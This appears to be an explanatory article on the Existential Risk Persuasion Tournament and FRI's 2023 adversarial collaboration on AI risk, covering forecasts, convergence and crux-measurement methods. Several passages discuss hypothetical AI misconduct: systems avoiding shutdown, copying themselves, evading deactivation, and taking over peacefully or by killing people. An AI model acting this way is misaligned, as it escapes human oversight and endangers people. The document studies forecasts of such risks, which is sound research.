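Ordinary tournaments pay for accuracy, which is little use when a question won't be resolved until 2100 or when the event would leave nobody alive to receive the money. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed adding rewards based on what other people think. The tournament therefore used three kinds of reward. For short-run questions, the organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For long-run questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters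 and experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

On each long-run question, participants also stated their own belief, with no money depending on it. The report concentrates on these answers, and the best-known results come from them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that poor incentives could explain the low estimates. People alive in 2100 will not be able to tell whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast, so participants had little to gain by shading their answers.

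### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts from the end of the tournament. In the rows for a particular risk, "experts" means specialists in that risk, if there were any. The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
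| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed by far the most about AI, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction. The experts' nuclear figure is uncertain because it is the median of at most a dozen people. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 4%.

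Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for some risks but not for others. The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a long record. They also gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For large natural pandemics, experts forecast 8% and superforecasters 4%, and Alexander considered both reasonable readings of the historical record. The groups disagreed more about events without precedent, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen as low as 0.01%.

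In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy examined whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers. He treated the tournament as the best available source on biological catastrophes, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advises running such calculations with both groups' forecasts and being less sure of the conclusion if it changes.

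The two groups' forecasts about the technology itself were much closer. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups barely differed on three tests of AI performance in 2030. They disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

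After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction from AI rose only to 1%, so doubt about whether AGI will arrive can't explain most of the gap. But Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. Both can be right, because people who agree on when AGI will arrive may still expect it to have very different abilities.

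The written arguments support the same conclusion. FRI's staff summarised about a million words on AI, so the summary reflects their choices about what to include. Worried participants expected rapid progress, doubted that engineers could make AI systems share human values and thought people would deploy powerful systems anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow, engineers to solve more of the problem and governments or companies to hold back dangerous systems. Some also argued that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them.

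Participants who gave high odds to an AI disaster also tended to give high odds to nuclear war and pandemics. This might reflect temperament, a considered view that civilisation is fragile, or a belief that AI will make the other dangers worse. Karger saw no way to distinguish between these explanations using the data.

Despite these differences, the groups had similar priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks or assign 100 more researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in a survey after the tournament, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on prevention.

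### How far the forecasts moved

To measure convergence, the organisers compared each group's median in the private first stage with its median at the end. The median AI expert began at 6% for extinction from AI by 2100 and finished at 3%. The median superforecaster began at 0.5% and finished at 0.38%. Whether that counts as convergence depends on the scale:

| Gap between the medians | Start | End | Reduction |
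|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Ratio | 12 | 7.9 | 34% |
| Log odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | 18% |

Karger said that the gap had roughly halved in percentage points but that the relative difference was still tenfold. In log odds, the fairest scale for measuring persuasion, more than four-fifths of the gap remained.

The superforecasters also moved away from the experts' higher initial median. Both medians fell, and the gap narrowed only because the experts' fell further. If argument caused the change, it persuaded the experts a little and, on balance, did not persuade the superforecasters. Karger also suggested that news during those months might have reassured the experts, because more people were starting to work on AI safety.

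The change in the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level, but only if each forecast is treated as independent. People on the same team had read the same arguments, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests, and Karger put little weight on the result. Forecasts converged somewhat on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from all causes. Too few people had given early forecasts on the short-run questions to allow a comparison.

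The difference between first and last forecasts also reflects everything that happened in between. Participants talked within their own group, then with the other group, then looked at other teams' forecasts, and read the news throughout. These stages could even have shifted forecasts in opposite directions. One participant wondered whether weeks in separate teams had encouraged tribal stubbornness before the two groups met. To isolate the effect of the debate, the organisers would have needed a control group of experts and superforecasters who gave forecasts at the same times without seeing anyone else's.

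Dropouts make the comparison even harder. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, leaving roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. A group's median forecast can fall because worried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If AI specialists dropped out at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 of the 32 remained, so a few departures could shift their median.

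Karger called the dropouts a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final forecasts. He thought the dropouts would probably have changed their minds little anyway. That is plausible, since the people who stayed changed theirs little, but the dropouts may have differed from people who stayed for four months of argument.

### Very small probabilities

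The organisers also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median forecasts were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters, and Karger's first thought was that surveying the public alone might have been enough.

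The team then asked the same people again, giving them a list of eight or ten rare events with the known odds of each. The median estimate for extinction from AI was now one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. For extinction from any cause, it was one in 15 million.

The second set of answers is not a reliable measure of the public's true opinion. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. But examples can help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000.

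Nobody tested the list of rare events on the tournament's own participants. They may have been less swayed by it, because superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and many experts arrived with settled views. Both groups also gave estimates of 0.004% when they had data on asteroids, so they did not treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. But the background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn participants towards that figure. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and did not want to exceed it.

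A study could test this by giving randomly chosen experts and superforecasters different examples, or none, before they answer. If the gap between the groups shrank sharply under one version, part of the disagreement would come from how each group turns "very unlikely" into a number. The experiment could not show which version gave the right probability. To find that out, researchers need to ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and FRI has begun such experiments.

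### What participants and readers criticised

McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He saw only a small part of the tournament, and the report describes some of the experts as well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. Still, spreading 32 AI specialists over many teams would have left some with few people who understood how the systems worked. Karger accepted that the recruitment was somewhat ad hoc and would have preferred to draw experts at random from a defined list, as surveys of computer science authors do. A study that did so could compare researchers who build AI systems with people who study the risks, to see whether the two groups' opinions differ.

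Some participants had doubts about the superforecasters as well. One believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he had never earned the title. Others remembered absurd answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. These are anecdotes from a few teams, but later organisers can easily check both complaints by publishing how each person qualified and counting contradictory forecasts.

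Participants also said that engagement in the debate declined. McCluskey thought most of the benefit had come within a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been forecasting for many weeks and no longer had to post in the forum. In one team, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Another participant kept wishing for video calls because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated subjects.

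Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one type of exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and they made no further progress. In better ones, one participant pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other changed a forecast. Karger noted that critics can always say participants should have tried harder. Organisers could test whether more effort helps by assigning some pairs to a moderated call and others to a forum, then checking whether the first group changes its forecasts more or at least describes the disagreement more accurately.

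The large number of questions made good debate harder. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have dropped most of the 59 questions and debated two: when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would pass from human to superhuman ability. Karger later agreed that there should have been fewer questions. It would be easy to test whether fewer questions improve debate by giving some teams a single subject and others the full list.

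Alexander's main objection was that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly met the arguments about extinction from AI before. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb them in a couple of months while debating a dozen other subjects. McCluskey's experience partly supports this. Many superforecasters he met saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, which surprised him because he had forgotten that intelligent people still thought so. His one clear success was in weakening one person's belief that an AI could never understand cause and effect, by pointing them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation.

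Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts who knew them best had also failed to make them convincing. Events did not quickly change people's minds either. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters, and most kept their estimates. Over roughly the same period, the forecast for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, rose from 6% to 15%. Metaculus attracts many people who worry about existential risk, so its users may have been more inclined to see the same news as a warning.

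Alexander had put extinction from AI at 33%. After studying the results, he lowered this to between 20% and 25%, still several times higher than either group's median, and joked that, like the participants, he was refusing to change his mind. The short-run questions are unlikely to force anyone to change position. The organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made very similar forecasts for the next few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

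A study devoted to AI alone, such as the one FRI ran in 2023, is a better test of whether unfamiliar arguments kept people from changing their minds.

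## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

FRI ran its next study in April and May 2023, partly to test whether the tournament's critics were right to blame shallow debate for the lack of agreement. For eight weeks, 22 people worked on one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024. A peer-reviewed version, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

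An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year (roughly 1% of its 2022 level) or the population below one million.

### Two camps and eight weeks

The organisers chose 11 skeptics from the tournament's participants. All 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants with their reasoning and cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

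To recruit the concerned camp, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject well, for example at Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI. They wanted people who could explain the case for concern clearly and who would probably put the risk above 10%. All 11 counted as domain experts, and several also had strong public records as forecasters.

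The camps were less distinct than this suggests. Three of the concerned participants started at 10% or lower, and two skeptics started above 1%. The most worried skeptic started at 3%, and the least worried of the concerned participants started at 4%.

FRI asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics worked longer partly because they had extra tasks. Before the debate, they had to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk recommended by the funder's staff. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The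 skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

Most of the debate took place in writing on a private forum. Moderators from FRI opened threads on the main disagreements and intervened a few times when an exchange turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

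In one forum thread, a skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake asked why an AI that wanted to be rid of humanity, and could live indefinitely, would hurry to finish within a human lifetime when it could slowly sterilise people instead. An FRI moderator, who admitted to speculating, suggested that the AI might hurry because the universe is expanding, which shrinks the resources within reach every year, and because humans who had built one powerful AI might build a rival. Another skeptic, Flint, answered that nearly all those resources lie beyond Earth, so an AI in a hurry should leave. Blake doubted that a superintelligent being would care so much about consuming resources. Nobody in the thread could point to an observation that would settle any of these disagreements.

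The participants also influenced the study. One suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes from AI, which FRI added, and participants proposed changes to FRI's account of why they disagreed. This follows the spirit of the psychologists' method, but unlike the consciousness researchers, FRI had no independent laboratory to collect and analyse the data.

### The forecasts before and after

The table gives each camp's forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

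| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned camp's final mean is slightly uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues give 23.8%, but the 11 individual forecasts in their appendix average 23.4%.

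Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five left them unchanged and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typing mistake. The skeptics' median forecast rose, but their mean forecast fell.

How much the camps converged depends on the scale:

| Gap between the medians | Start | End | Reduction |
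|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Ratio | 250 | 167 | 33% |
| Log odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

A forecast of 25% means odds of 0.25/0.75, or 0.333, and log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of −1.10. A forecast of 0.10% means odds of 0.001 and log odds of −6.91, so the camps began 5.81 apart. Their final forecasts of 20% and 0.12% have log odds of −1.39 and −6.72, a gap of about 5.34, which is more than nine-tenths of the original.

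The choice of scale also affects how much each camp appears to have moved. The concerned camp accounts for almost all of the narrowing in percentage points, because the skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% is only 0.02 points, but the skeptics account for about two-fifths of it in log odds. Log odds are the better guide to persuasion, while percentage points are more useful for multiplying a risk by the number of lives at stake.

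The tournament's gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction had closed by 18% on the log-odds scale, more than twice as much as the gap in the adversarial collaboration, even though the tournament's debate was much less focused. The comparison is rough, because the tournament asked a narrower question and about half of its experts dropped out. But it provides no evidence that longer and better conversations brought people closer together.

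Each camp had 11 members, and the same person in each held the sixth-ranked, or median, forecast at the start and the end. One person's revision therefore lowered the concerned median from 25% to 20%, and another's raised the skeptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12%. If the concerned participant had not changed their forecast, that camp's median would have stayed at 25%, even though five others had lowered theirs. The concerned camp did become less worried as a whole, since its members' log odds fell by an average of 0.27, close to the median's fall of 0.29. The skeptics' change is too small and too dependent on one person to show anything about the camp.

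FRI also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant put the probability at 32%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%. Skeptics evidently found mass death much more plausible than human extinction. The 31-percentage-point gap between the camps is wider than their gap on existential catastrophe, the main question. In log odds, however, the gap is 3.84, which is 28% smaller than the final gap on the main question. Changing the question thus narrowed the log-odds gap about three times as much as eight weeks of debate had.

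One skeptic called 1% a high risk, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance. People with very different forecasts can therefore agree that the danger deserves serious attention.

### What participants said had moved them

The participants explained most of their revisions in writing. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted enough to make a slowdown in AI research more likely, and mentioned a recent public statement on the risk by leading figures in the field. Another, whose revision moved the median, wrote that people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the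 United States would probably adopt some useful regulation.

The six forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and the three participants who cited policy account for 38 of those points. The debate may still have contributed. The participant who moved to 18% had left regulation out of the original forecast and added it after "thinking a bit more deeply", as the project asked people to do.

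The other three gave different reasons or none. One had based a forecast partly on how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and lowered it from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that the record was less bleak than expected. Another went from 4% to 2.4% without explanation. The most worried participant went from 65% to 55% and credited the forum discussions and the short forecasting exercises. The discussions had drawn this person's attention to futures in which AI takes over and people survive, at least for a while. The participant now gave such futures about a 10% chance. Because they did not count as catastrophes, the forecast fell even though the participant had not come to see AI as safer.

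Some of the skeptics did respond to arguments. One raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The same skeptic later lowered it, expecting new regulation to hold back openly shared AI research and so slow AI development, and finished at 2%, down from 3% at the start. Another went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a dangerous period in which AI systems would have growing control over people but would not yet be clearly superior to them. The skeptic whose revision moved the median had become less sure about where AI development was heading, and thought people might come to depend on AI too much to restrict it.

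Other revisions had more to do with the act of forecasting. One skeptic raised a forecast to 0.3% after realising that the definition included a collapse before 2100 that led to extinction much later. The same skeptic then lowered it to 0.2%, because closer study of the $1 trillion threshold suggested that at least 85% of people would have to die to reach it. Another doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher. A third expected a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that the current forecast was therefore too low. Under the rules of probability, anyone who expects future evidence to raise a forecast on average should raise it now. This skeptic moved from one in 100 million to one in a million, a large change in log odds that is too small to show up in summaries that use percentage points.

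Stated reasons are weak evidence about causes, because people often don't know why they changed their minds. The concerned participants cited policy most often when their forecasts fell, even though they had generally predicted that particular AI policies would hardly affect those forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues note this inconsistency. It may simply reflect the difference between a change in the public mood and the passage of a particular law.

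### What the design could not separate

The organisers chose the camps by opinion, but this also divided participants almost entirely by profession. Every concerned participant was a domain expert, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. If the skeptics held firm, that could be because superforecasters distrust long arguments, because people who already disagree are hard to persuade, or both. A study with concerned superforecasters, such as McCluskey, and more skeptical experts could separate these explanations. Choosing people by opinion made sense because Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to investigate a sharp disagreement, but the results do not show what experts and superforecasters in general believe.

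In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, readers argued about what it meant that the skeptics had not been persuaded. David Mathers, a superforecaster, thought that people should lose some confidence in a complicated argument if careful forecasters spend many hours on it and remain unmoved. A participant in the study replied that FRI had picked these forecasters because they disagreed, so they were not a random sample. Mathers answered that the tournament had chosen its superforecasters much more loosely, and that they had not become more worried either. One of the two experts in the skeptical camp also thought the skeptics' lack of movement was informative, because deeper study could have exposed holes in their early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points.

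The skeptics were selected more strictly than it may appear. They had already spent a summer hearing the case for concern and afterward put the risk below 1%. Their starting median was 0.10%, about a quarter of the tournament superforecasters' final 0.38%, even though the new study defined catastrophe more broadly than the tournament had. People who have resisted one long attempt at persuasion will probably resist the next, so the study may underestimate how much an ordinary superforecaster would change their forecast.

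The skeptics also received more preparation. They were given the reading list and nearly all the contact with outside experts, while the concerned camp had no comparable introduction to the skeptical arguments. This addressed Alexander's complaint about unfamiliar arguments, but it made the study a more thorough test of whether skeptics would become worried than of whether the concerned camp would become less so. The concerned camp's median forecast nevertheless moved further, even when measured in log odds.

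Open Philanthropy funded the study, its staff recommended participants and reading, and one of its experts answered the skeptics' questions. A panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe, and more than 80% of them would have to agree. FRI tried to balance the panel by drawing half of it from staff who work on global health and half from staff who work on long-run risks. The panel will probably never have to meet, but skeptics still have to accept one side's funder as the judge. For a question about AI regulation, each camp would recommend half of the judges, which is closer to the psychologists' rule that both sides should trust the arbiter.

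Like the tournament, the study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the debate from that of the news. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, two weeks before the study began, and politicians and newspapers spent the following months discussing the dangers of AI. The nearest substitute for a control group was FRI's informal check that May on a few of the tournament's forecasters, but it involved too few people and covered too long a period to show how the 22 participants' forecasts would have changed in April and May without the debate. The news may have reassured people who were worried about weak regulation and alarmed people who had thought AI was mostly hype, which would make the camps converge even without the debate. It may also have hidden an effect of the debate by pushing some forecasts in the opposite direction.

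Regression to the mean is a further problem. When researchers choose people for their extreme answers, some of those answers are extreme partly by chance, and the same people tend to give more moderate ones the next time. Two features of the study reduce this problem. FRI chose the skeptics on their 2022 forecasts but measured change from a new forecast in April 2023, so much of the regression should have happened before the debate. It chose the concerned participants on reputation and expected views, which are less subject to chance than a single number. But first attempts at such a hard question probably contained errors, and the skeptics' answers show signs of this. Their two highest forecasts fell, their two lowest rose, and one of the lowest had contained a typing mistake. The skeptics moved towards the middle of their own group at least as clearly as they moved towards the concerned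 group.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many participants did not credit the debate for their revisions, and they kept the study small so that people could engage deeply. Their list of limitations mostly covers how hard it is to forecast distant events and the disagreements within each camp. They do not mention the lack of a control group or regression to the mean. These omissions matter more for explaining the small convergence than for the main result, because a gap of more than a hundredfold remained after the eight weeks.

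### Whether losing control counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe leaves out an outcome that many people worried about AI fear most, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a comment on FRI's announcement. Greenblatt's forecasts were otherwise similar to the concerned camp's, but the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk that Greenblatt expected from an AI takeover. Greenblatt thought that an economy run by AI would probably grow very fast instead of collapsing, and that whoever was in power would probably keep some humans alive.

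Greenblatt described several futures that would not count. AI systems might kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. They might become partners of a powerful country and gradually take it over, without having a reason to kill large numbers of people. Or they might win legal rights and acquire most of the world's property by working and trading. Greenblatt accepted that people could disagree about how bad the peaceful versions would be, since everyone alive might still live well. They would still be existential catastrophes as Ord and other philosophers use the term, which includes any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

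Josh Rosenberg replied that FRI had first wanted a definition close to Ord's. After interviewing experts, the team could not find a satisfactory rule for deciding whether humanity's potential had been destroyed or a bad society was beyond recovery. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. Rosenberg also pointed to the question about 60% of humanity dying, on which the camps still disagreed widely.

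That reply shows that the dispute does not depend on whether a few people survive, but it does not address a takeover that kills no one. The extra survey that a participant had suggested gives FRI a little more support. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, but only 5% that AI or its users would more than halve the population without extinction, and 1% that AI would make life miserable for most people without anyone intending it. Extinction therefore seems to have been this camp's main fear. But the survey had no separate category for humans losing power. If AI took over peacefully and people remained healthy and content, that would count as the survey's best outcome, to which the concerned camp gave 38%.

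FRI asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Greenblatt found the answers hard to interpret, because humans might willingly follow AI advisers that served their interests, or might gradually merge with machines. Rosenberg agreed that the question was highly imperfect, but thought a four-century difference must reflect very different expectations about AI.

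The definition also affected the measured change. The participant who went from 65% to 55% had moved about 10 percentage points from extinction to takeover with survivors. If the definition had included takeover, that forecast might not have changed, in which case only five of the concerned participants would have become less worried.

Greenblatt suggested asking whether AI systems had such firm control that they could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The question would also have to exclude successors that humanity had chosen and would still be happy with. Rosenberg welcomed the idea for future studies. The revised question would be closer to what many concerned people fear, but someone would have to judge whether the people who handed over power would have regretted it.

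## Finding the questions that would change minds

The 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration finished almost as far apart as they had started. Besides trying to persuade each other, they had to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Karger and colleagues had argued in 2022 that forecasting tournaments should measure how much a question bears on the larger issue. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had quantified this for AI.

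### From 250 ideas to four questions

Participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas during video calls and in forum threads on subjects such as robotics and policy. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into yes-or-no questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the resulting 33 "flash" questions.

FRI then worded four questions more carefully and asked for about an hour's work on each. Three had deadlines in 2030:

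- whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 AI policies that Luke Muehlhauser had proposed in an article for Open Philanthropy
- whether AI would cause two disasters, the later one killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage
- whether evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down

The fourth was whether world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070.

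For every question, participants gave P(C), the probability that the crux would happen, and P(U|C), the probability of a catastrophe if it did. (U stands for the "ultimate question".) Nobody had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe if the crux did not happen. FRI calculated it as the only value consistent with the other answers:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, gives some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if the event happened. The formula gives an estimate of 29.7% if it does not happen. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The forecasts of FRI's example skeptic, who starts at 1%, pass the same check.

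Some participants' own answers were inconsistent. For example, a skeptic who puts the overall risk at 1% can't consistently give a crux a 20% chance of happening and put the risk at 10% if it does, because those two answers imply an overall risk of at least 2%. FRI discarded 13 inconsistent answers, about 2% of the total number.

### Measuring how much an answer matters

The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects to learn about U from the answer to C. FRI bases it on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If someone replaces an old forecast p with a new forecast q, and q is right, their expected log score improves by

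K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is the average improvement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

VOI = P(C) × K[P(U|C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × K[P(U|not C), P(U)]

The most informative question imaginable would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. As McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain, the VOI of that question equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty: −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), where p is P(U). Dividing a crux's VOI by this maximum gives the "percent of maximum", the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would be expected to remove. With base-10 logarithms, which match FRI's published figures, the two examples come out as follows:

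| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Largest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The value of information (VOI) is more than five times higher for the concerned forecaster than for the skeptic, mainly because the skeptic is already nearly certain and has little left to learn. The skeptic's question does better when VOI is measured as a share of what each forecaster could learn.

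FRI built these examples to match its results. The median value for a participant's most informative question was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned camp and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because the best of three dozen rough answers is likely to be inflated by error. A typical participant would still have at least nine-tenths of their uncertainty after learning the answer to their best question.

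### When an answer narrows the gap

The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to a disagreement. If two people's forecasts of a catastrophe are a and b, FRI measures their disagreement as

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

This is what each would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The sum simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it combines two of the scales that researchers use to measure persuasion. VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

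VOD = D(now) − [r × D(if C happens) + (1 − r) × D(if it does not)]

Here r is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C). To calculate r, FRI multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. The percent of maximum is VOD divided by D(now). FRI calls a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

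By this definition, a question can narrow a gap in expectation only if the two people disagree about how likely the answer is. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20%, Ben puts it at 2%, and both give a crux a 50% chance. Ann would move to 30% or 10%, and Ben to 3% or 1%. The gap is 18 points now and would become 27 or 9 points, which average 18. This always happens when people agree on P(C), because each person's conditional forecasts must average back to their present forecast. On FRI's scale, Ann and Ben's expected disagreement rises by 2.6%. The general proof relies on K being jointly convex, which means that its value for two averaged forecasts is never greater than the average of its values for the separate pairs. Two people with the same P(C) therefore always have a VOD of zero or less.

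Whether disagreement about P(C) narrows the gap between two forecasts also depends on whether the more worried person expects good news or bad news. If that person thinks an alarming event is likelier than the skeptic does, the compromise probability is lower than the worried person's and higher than the skeptic's. Using it lowers the worried person's expected forecast and, if the skeptic would also find the event alarming, raises the skeptic's, so the gap narrows. If the event would be reassuring, the same disagreement widens the gap.

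The question about Muehlhauser's policies is an example of this widening. The median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that the US would adopt at least four of them by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 15%. Everyone in the concerned camp would become less worried if that happened, so they already expected good news that the skeptics did not. For the median pair, the question had a VOD of −7.1% of the present disagreement. The question with the most negative VOD, at −10.3%, was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk.

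### The best shared crux

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, known in 2023 as ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. This was the best shared crux for 49 pairs, counting both its flash and its in-depth version, while the runner-up was best for only seven. The pair with the median result were Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned camp:

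| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. FRI takes 5.35% off the gap in points and reports a narrowing from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either method, the best shared question available would narrow the gap by about one point.

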